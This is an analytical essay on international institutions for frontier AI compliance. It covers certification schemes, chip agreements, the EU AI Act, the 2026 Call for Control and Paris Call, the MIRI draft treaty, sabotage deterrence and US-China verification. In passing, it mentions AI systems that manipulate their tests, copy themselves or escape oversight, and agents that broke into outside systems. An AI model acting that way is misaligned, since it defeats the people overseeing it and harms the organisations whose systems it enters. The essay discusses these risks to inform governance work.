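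The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The United States separately checks countries against the same standards and can bar the airlines of any country that fails. Countries that fall short often get help before they are punished. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

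Under the AI version, each country would have to license three groups: developers of models above a compute threshold, companies that train on a large scale, and big data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 advanced chips as possible thresholds. These are consistent, since 1,000 chips take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

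National regulators would inspect the companies, so a leading laboratory would not have to show its methods to foreign inspectors. A small country could ask the organisation to inspect on its behalf. The design covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to take longer. A government could therefore keep its certificate no matter what a defence laboratory trained.

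### Following one breach to its penalty

Suppose the organisation adopts the training-run rule with a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A company in a member country carries out a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ with no outside evaluation, and hides it by booking the work as two jobs for two customers. The case could then go through six steps:

1. **Detection.** The data centre reports two customers, each using 60,000 chips for a month, which keeps each just over halfway to the limit. An employee tells the national regulator that the two jobs trained one model.
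2. **National response.** The regulator fines the company, suspends its licence and orders an evaluation. If it does all this, the country has met its obligations and the case ends here.
3. **Audit.** If the regulator does nothing, the organisation investigates, offers help and sets a deadline.
4. **Decision.** If the country misses the deadline, the organisation's board votes to withdraw its certificate.
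5. **Penalty.** The other members stop buying the country's AI products and selling it chips, under laws they have already passed.
6. **Return.** The country regains its certificate once its regulator acts.

Trager and colleagues set no timetable for this. If the tip-off took two months, the regulator then failed to act for three, the audit and deadline took six and the vote took one, the penalty would start a year after a training run that lasted a month. Certification could not stop that model, so it would have to work in advance, by giving governments a reason to supervise their companies. The final penalty falls on every AI exporter in the country, so companies that had obeyed the rule would press their government to punish the one that had not.

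Members might also fail to impose the penalty, since a trade ban hurts them too and each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of each member's own certificate. Suppose a certificate is worth 15 to an ordinary member: 8 for access to the American market, 4 for the European one and 3 for all the rest. If cutting off an offender costs the member 5, it will do so, because refusing would mean losing its certificate, which is worth 15.

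If the United States left, the certificate would still be worth 7 and the remaining members would continue to enforce the rule. If Europe left as well, the certificate would be worth only 3 and they would stop. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could make enforcement collapse in this way. Members would also have less reason to enforce the rule against the United States itself. If giving up American chips and models cost each member 12, none would do it to keep a certificate that was worth 7 without the American market.

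### An agency backed by a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricted access to chips as the only penalty. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Governments could apply the same condition at home by letting a developer acquire enough chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted oversight.

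Chips are easier to stop at a border than software or products designed with AI. They also come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

Both institutions would grow in stages. The agency would begin with joint testing by national AI safety institutes (government bodies that evaluate models) and only later monitor countries and try out data centre inspections. The chip agreement would start with a serial number and a register entry for each chip, then add random audits, and then security features built into the chips.

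Belfield's plan differs from Chips for Peace, O'Keefe's plan for a chip-supplying coalition, mainly in emphasis. In both, an organisation sets or certifies standards and the countries that control the chip supply impose the penalty. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies run a joint project to train frontier models, and that agreements with adversaries come last. His plan would therefore give other countries a more predictable test for getting chips, but there would be little to withhold from the United States, or from China once China can make enough of its own.

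It also depends on frontier training still needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. He accepted that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better methods, or training spread over many sites, made it unnecessary to concentrate so much compute.

### A treaty that starts at a threshold

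A conditional treaty applies only to models that cross an agreed level of risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend one with a compute threshold. Auditors would examine each model above the threshold, as well as its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The power to pause would close the largest gap in the training-run rule, which lets a developer continue after an alarming result.

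A country with no frontier developer loses almost nothing by signing, which should encourage broad membership. Countries with such developers will care a great deal about where the training compute threshold is set. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ operations, which one H100 chip could perform in a month, to 10²⁵, which would take 10,000 H100s the same time. One three-level proposal would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

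Whoever holds the power to pause would also have to decide what justifies using it. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the steps of making a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. With current tests, Righetti's approach would lead to few pauses and theirs to many, so a treaty that didn't settle who bears the burden of proof would postpone the hardest part of the bargain.

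| Design | Who judges a breach | Main penalty | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | An international organisation | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Every certified country |
| Agency and chip agreement | An international agency | Loss of advanced chips | The countries that export chips |
| Conditional treaty | A network of safety institutes | A pause in development | In practice, the developer's own government |

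### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union already uses conditional market access, though it applies to companies rather than countries. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

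The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million, whereas New York's law allows $1 million for a first violation.

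Four months is too short to judge these powers by their results. The AI Office can ask for documents and settle problems without announcing it, so outsiders see only part of what it does. Large European cases also take time. The first big technology platforms had to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, from March 2024, and the first fines, on Apple and Meta, came 13 months later. At that speed, the first fine on an AI developer would come in about September 2027.

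The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Lawyers call the wider influence of such laws the Brussels effect. Trager and colleagues cite Europe's data protection law, which changed the privacy policies of Apple, Google and Microsoft and influenced legislation in at least 120 countries. The effect could be stronger for AI evaluations. A company can write a separate privacy policy for Europeans, but it usually trains one model for everyone, so an evaluation done for Europe also gives it information about the model that Brazilians use.

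But a large market gives its regulators only limited power over developers. Suppose a developer earns 20 a year in Europe and 80 elsewhere. It will accept an evaluation that costs 5, but if complying meant delaying the model everywhere at a cost of 25, it would lose less by leaving Europe. Companies do hold products back. In 2024, Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

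The Act also falls short of the training-run rule. Developers may do the required evaluation themselves, although a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed calls for outside evaluators in many cases. A company can avoid most of the Act's duties for a model it uses only for its own research, because those duties apply only when a model is put on the market. The Act exempts military and national security uses. Fines would also do little to deter a Chinese developer that gives its model away and has no revenue or property in Europe.

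### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN's two AI bodies produce information and discussion, not rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The panel summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's first members in February 2026, but 117 countries voted in favour.

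On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). If governments came to accept the panel's account of which capabilities are dangerous, they would have one less thing to dispute when someone crossed a threshold. That could help with compliance, even though a panel like this cannot catch violators.

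Two days later, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). They spoke to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto sanctions over a breach by their own developers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but said the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

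China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put it forward in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. China offered Shanghai as the headquarters and invited interested countries to work out the details. As first presented, the organisation was meant to share technology, align national policies and help developing countries catch up. China did not propose inspectors or penalties for it.

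Such an organisation could attract countries that the American coalition leaves out, because it would offer them benefits and ask little in return. It would do little to secure compliance with a training limit unless members later accepted conditions. China could set such conditions, for instance by reserving technical help for countries that report serious incidents. But other countries would then depend on China's goodwill for that help, much as they now depend on America's for chips.

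### The Call for Control

The largest diplomatic initiative of late 2026 came from neither power. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
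- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call is cautiously worded. Its first request is for testing before deployment, which comes after training, so a company could meet it and still break the training-run rule. The Call addresses this request to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The new institution would bring states together after a threshold had been crossed, but the Call gives it no power to stop the developer. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding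 and sets no thresholds.

The Finnish president's page lists 22 signatories of the Call at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of the countries are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other twelve are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are missing, as Britain and France were at that point, so few of the companies the Call addresses are based in a country whose leader signed it.

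### From New York to Paris

The main follow-up so far is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which President Emmanuel Macron organised and which cites the Call for Control as background. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed in September, and Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone were new. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States is not a signatory.

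Unlike the Call for Control, the Paris text has company signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is more specific than anything in the September statement. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results.

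The text also commits the signatories to strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, which leaves national governments to decide what the signatories must do. As long as the United States has no binding federal standard, this clause commits an American developer to very little. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. The text contains no penalties or deadlines.

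The second document is weaker on institutions than the first. In September, leaders wanted UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification. In November, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The word "verification" appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian page also lists fewer countries and is marked as being updated, so it may reproduce an earlier draft.

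Smaller steps have followed. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed that their AI testing bodies would work together more closely, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Britain also plans to raise AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

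### What the signatories could withhold

The countries behind the Call for Control lack frontier developers but still have leverage, though most of it is hard to use. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and German companies make the mirrors and lasers inside them. Stopping sales would eventually slow every frontier developer. But existing machines would keep working for years, the shortage would hurt the signatories' own industries, and the United States could retaliate, since the machines also contain American parts.

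Singapore, Norway and the United Arab Emirates host data centres and could bar unevaluated training runs from them. But a developer would probably move the run to a country with weaker requirements. Singapore and the Emirates, which came under new American chip restrictions in November, also need American chips more than American developers need their data centres.

Access to the European market is easier to use, because the Commission can apply existing law without a new agreement. If countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore adopted matching rules, a developer would lose more by ignoring them. In the earlier example, the certificate was worth 7 without the American market, which would be enough to influence a small country or a company with many customers abroad, but not a government that thought a decisive lead in AI was at stake.

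### Too slow, too weak and too easy to avoid?

Critics of broad institutions can point to how slowly the AI Act took effect. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for frontier models until August 2026. The Act involved only 27 countries, which already shared a parliament and a court, so a worldwide negotiation would probably take longer. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was being negotiated, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal barely covered.

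Supporters would reply that a law can set out the duties and leave the technical details to a faster process. Experts took less than a year to draft the code that accompanies the AI Act. Trager and colleagues likewise propose negotiating the structure of their organisation separately from its standards, and think states could agree on the structure within six months of a summit. That seems optimistic, because the structure determines who has power over the standards.

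Broad agreement also tends to produce weak rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is legally binding, but it exempts national security and lets each country choose how to apply its principles to private companies. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to supervising models.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 address the same four functions, in similar terms and drawing on the same few international texts, but that they differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger to decide which models face extra duties. A certifying body of willing governments could therefore agree fairly quickly on which subjects its standards should cover, but it would still have to persuade most members to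 adopt a threshold that their own laws lack.

A country or company that dislikes one institution's rules can turn to another, a practice scholars call forum-shopping. In the 1980s developing countries resisted stronger patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, so the United States and its allies moved the issue into trade negotiations, where they could offer and threaten more. AI developers can do the same on a smaller scale, as OpenAI did when it presented its outside assessors under the White House accord rather than Altman's stricter pledge.

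The most serious objection is that these institutions have no power over the strongest states. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the nuclear agency does for those most advanced in atomic technology, or giving them more votes. This might persuade the strongest states to join, but it would also help them block findings against themselves, and none of the designs described here solves this problem well.

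The replies are stronger when the rule-breaker is not a leading power. Governments are more likely to accept a finding from a body they belong to than an accusation from a rival. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. A shared body can also combine incident reports from many countries and notice that two similar accidents have the same cause.

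Shared rules may also last longer. The United States dropped its Diffusion Rule after a change of president, whereas no single government can repeal the EU's AI Act. The procedures that slow the passage of European law also slow its repeal, which helps companies and countries that have to invest in order to comply.

A shared institution also does not need every country at the start. Trager and colleagues recommend that a smaller group begin while wider talks continue. The group would have something to offer countries that join later, and negotiators in the wider talks would know that the group could go ahead without them. A group without the United States or China could still develop standards and train inspectors, but most frontier training would take place outside it.

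### One central body or many overlapping ones?

By the end of 2026, governments wanting to discuss frontier AI could choose among the UN panel and dialogue, the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the network of safety institutes, the follow-up to the Paris Call and China's proposal. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) examines whether a single organisation would do better, drawing on the history of other regimes.

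A single body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. It would also make it easier for small countries to take part, since few foreign ministries can send AI experts to many separate sets of meetings. If well designed, it might discourage forum-shopping. But a central organisation can be slow and brittle, and it often has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The paper concludes that a poorly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because states would struggle to replace it.

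Forum-shopping can even improve a rule. The conflict over patents ended in a trade agreement that many developing countries considered unfair, but it included binding dispute settlement, which the older organisation had never managed to provide. Separate bodies can also try different methods. If the European AI Office and Britain's institute test the same model in different ways, each may find dangers that the other misses.

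The argument for centralisation is strongest for tasks that work only when everyone does them the same way, such as defining a serious incident or counting the compute in a training run. If one country counts fine-tuning and another does not, a developer can choose the country where its run stays under the limit. Testing needs less uniformity, as long as regulators accept one another's results.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* expected fragmentation to continue, and advised watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or left gaps. The Paris Call provides a test of this, because its signatories promised evaluation results in a standard format and a shared public collection of them. If European regulators start to rely on British or Japanese evaluations when they decide whether a model may stay on the market, the existing bodies will have begun to work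 as one system without a new organisation above them.

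## Can the United States and China bind each other, and then everyone else?

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control, and neither can order the other to obey a rule. An agreement between them would therefore differ from both of the usual ways of securing compliance, since it would have neither a leader above the parties nor a wide membership to share control. The two together would, however, have more power over third countries than either has alone.

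An agreement between the United States and China would have two purposes. The first is mutual restraint, in which each power limits its own developers because the other does the same. The second is joint enforcement, in which they make third countries keep to the limit. With nuclear weapons, the superpowers were much better at joint enforcement than at mutual restraint.

Joint enforcement is stronger because it removes the alternative supplier. Suppose again that American and allied chips and models are worth 20 to a third country, and that it loses 12 by obeying a rule. If Chinese substitutes are half as good, it loses only 10 by refusing, so it refuses. If China also stops selling and the remaining substitutes provide a tenth of the value, it loses 18 by refusing, so it obeys.

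The tasks of binding each other and binding everyone else also overlap. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. A limit that applied only on Chinese territory would not cover them, so the United States would need the help of the countries that host them from the start.

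### A treaty with two countries in charge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty to bind the United States and China, and then other countries. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The four expect that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt.

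The treaty would create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and could act only if both agreed. The Technical Body would track chips, check how they are used and review research, but either Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Technical Body's director-general could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

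| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training above 10²² operations but below those limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | The chips must be in a declared facility that monitors can inspect |

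Members would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities and would update the register every 90 days. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because such advances would weaken the limit.

The United States and China would each check compliance separately. The Technical Body would give both of them everything it learned, unfiltered, and each would add what its own intelligence agencies found. Other members would promise not to interfere with satellites and similar surveillance, and would offer asylum to people who reported violations.

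A suspected breach would go through three steps:

1. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can order a surprise inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. Each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which could include disrupting the project before it succeeds.

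Countries that refused to join would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project in one of those countries. MIRI considers this pressure essential. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

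### Where the draft is weakest

The two founders, the United States and China, could each block a case against themselves, a protection other members would not have. A surprise inspection would need the consent of the whole Council, so each founder could veto inspections of its own sites. The Council would also need both founders' votes to find a violation.

A veto would arouse suspicion, but perhaps not enough to justify a response. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance that China is hiding a training project. A cheat would refuse an inspection nine times in ten, and an honest government would refuse three times in ten to protect military secrets. After a refusal, the chance that China is cheating is

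(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent.

That might justify more spying, but hardly an attack or the end of the treaty. The veto matters most at undeclared sites, because inspectors from both countries would already be at the declared ones. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, which raises the problem of the exempt defence laboratory again.

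A second difficulty is that a state could break out quickly. At the speeds assumed earlier, a declared site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours. If its government expelled the inspectors, everyone would know at once, but the five days allowed for an explanation and one more for access would let the site perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The low limit gives other states some time, because a cheating state would have to train for weeks to go far beyond existing models. The Council could not switch the chips off remotely if the cheating state had a veto.

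The ban on research is harder to check than the limit on training. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them, but it accepts that a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice. If secret work kept improving methods at the rate assumed earlier, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to require monitoring, could train it in about 22 days.

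The draft would also require the United States and China to agree about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its territory. MIRI suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The legal case for force is weaker, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and many governments reject a right to strike first.

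MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for this treaty. It suggests starting with transparency and measures to build confidence.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive lead, because that could threaten the great power's own survival. Each side knows this, so neither should try to gain such a lead. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

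The sabotage could escalate from spying to hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then to open attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this threat already exists and want governments to make it more stable.

Whether it deters depends on how often sabotage would work. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth G, a failed bid costs L, and rivals stop the bid with probability q. The bid is not worth making if (1 − q)G ≤ qL, or

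q ≥ G / (G + L).

Let G be 100. If a state that fails loses only a training run worth 20, rivals must stop at least 83 per cent of attempts. If they have a 70 per cent chance of noticing in time and their sabotage then works 60 per cent of the time, they stop only 42 per cent. If failure also led to a war with losses of 300, stopping 25 per cent would be enough. But a state might not believe its rival would start such a war.

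In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could follow each other's progress closely enough. Chips and buildings are imperfect signs of what a laboratory has achieved, and a breakthrough in training methods might leave no trace outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are poorly protected against spies, so rivals can learn much more than satellites show. That is plausible for today's large companies, but it would be less true of a small military project designed to be secret.

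It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. The most dangerous step may be a loop in which AI systems improve AI without human help, but companies automate research gradually, so no particular day separates ordinary work from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter even when the line is vague, and that governments can clarify it by talking. The MIRI draft offers a much clearer line, a threshold number of computing operations, although that threshold could be too high or too low.

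The third objection concerns escalation. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side promises to retaliate if attacked, but here the side that wants to preserve the balance has to attack first, possibly because of a mistake, and its rival may strike back. To reduce the danger, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals inspect enough to see that an ordinary data centre is harmless.

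The last recommendation may be hard to combine with the threat. A country that expects sabotage has good reason to bury its data centres, scatter them and keep foreigners away. In Iran, bombing damaged the nuclear programme but also left inspectors unable to see what survived. Threats of sabotage could support a treaty that already had inspectors, but would work less well in place of one, because they encourage the secrecy that makes detection difficult.

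### Checking a rival without trusting it

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, claims that nobody could verify Chinese commitments to slow down, and China could make the same objection to American commitments.

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published a joint answer to this problem, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts by turning goals into claims that someone can check. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague, for example, but an inspector could test a promise that no training run at ten named sites will exceed 10²⁶ operations. The paper then discusses verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. Of the methods described earlier, staff interviews would probably count as oversight, repeating stretches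 of a training run as proof, and devices beside the chips as infrastructure.

The methods differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues call for more testing with governments and companies. They do not claim that the two countries could start immediately. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, since neither is likely to rely on a device that the other designed alone. Their paper weakens Sacks's claim by showing that researchers from both countries can agree on what to check, but it does not refute the claim, because the two governments have not agreed to allow the checks.

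Earlier cooperation gives some idea of what each country would accept. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or x-ray some of the vehicles that left, but it did not let them enter the factories. Monitors could similarly measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic from outside, though MIRI thinks reliable checks would also need people or devices inside.

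China has also let American inspectors see records it once kept secret. For more than a decade, it refused to let them check the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel those companies from American stock exchanges. The two countries reached a deal in 2022, and American inspectors then examined audit papers in Hong Kong and reported complete access. The threat worked because China's companies needed the exchanges. But two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so some of the most sensitive records may have stayed out of reach.

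The United States and China have also worked together in third countries. In 2017 and 2018, they and the IAEA helped replace weapons-grade uranium in Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria. The host governments wanted the help, so this was much easier than forcing a reluctant country to stop training a model would be.

Wagman (2026), a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work despite little trust between the two countries. In her view, they need to agree only that neither gains from AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If a sign appeared while safeguards were lagging, each country would slow or pause specified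 work.

Under this plan, verification could be imperfect as long as it made cheating detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that complying was the better choice. In Gan's model, fairly modest odds of timely discovery were enough to deter a breach, which supports the general idea.

The warning signs are the weak part of Wagman's plan. A rival could notice an unusual increase in the other country's chips, but only people inside a laboratory would see that a model had begun to manipulate its tests. Outside evaluators working there could too, but as Wagman points out, an evaluator inside an American company does not reassure China. The evaluators would have to report to both governments, or each government would have to rely on its spies. A country would also be tempted to explain away a warning sign in its own laboratories, so the pact would need someone else to decide when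 a pause begins.

Sacks is therefore closest to the truth about promises not to do certain research. He is too pessimistic about limits on very large training runs, which need so many chips and so much power that each country could probably catch the other cheating often enough to matter.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May. China announced talks on AI as a formal outcome of the meeting, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that the United States had issued no matching statement.

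Xi's state visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The next exchange was due by the end of November.

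An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive Chinese or American systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The government responsible would have to convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. That would be especially urgent if each government already expected the other to sabotage its data centres.

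Such a channel gives neither country a way to check the other's account. As of mid-November it was also unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing group with technical, industry and cybersecurity members, modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. The group would also review each incident afterwards, which, unlike a telephone line alone, could gradually establish what each side considers acceptable.

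Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

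The public evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be positive and added that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

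If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how developers train it, so either country could comply while carrying out the largest training run ever without any evaluation. It may also change little, since few generals want to hand a major operation entirely to a machine.

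Nothing the leaders announced in Shenzhen would limit training or put pressure on third countries. Trump told the summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could still accept a deal between two governments, since he might not regard it as globalist, but he had given no sign of wanting one that would slow American companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which would require much less of both governments than a treaty.

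In the weeks after Shenzhen, the two governments had more contact but agreed to no limits on AI. China complained that the new American chip rules broke the presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Even so, on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and other minerals, according to The Straits Times. China was waiting to see how strictly the United States would apply its rules. In trade at least, the two countries can keep a bargain going despite a disputed breach, without a court or inspectors, because each can hurt the other and would prefer not to.

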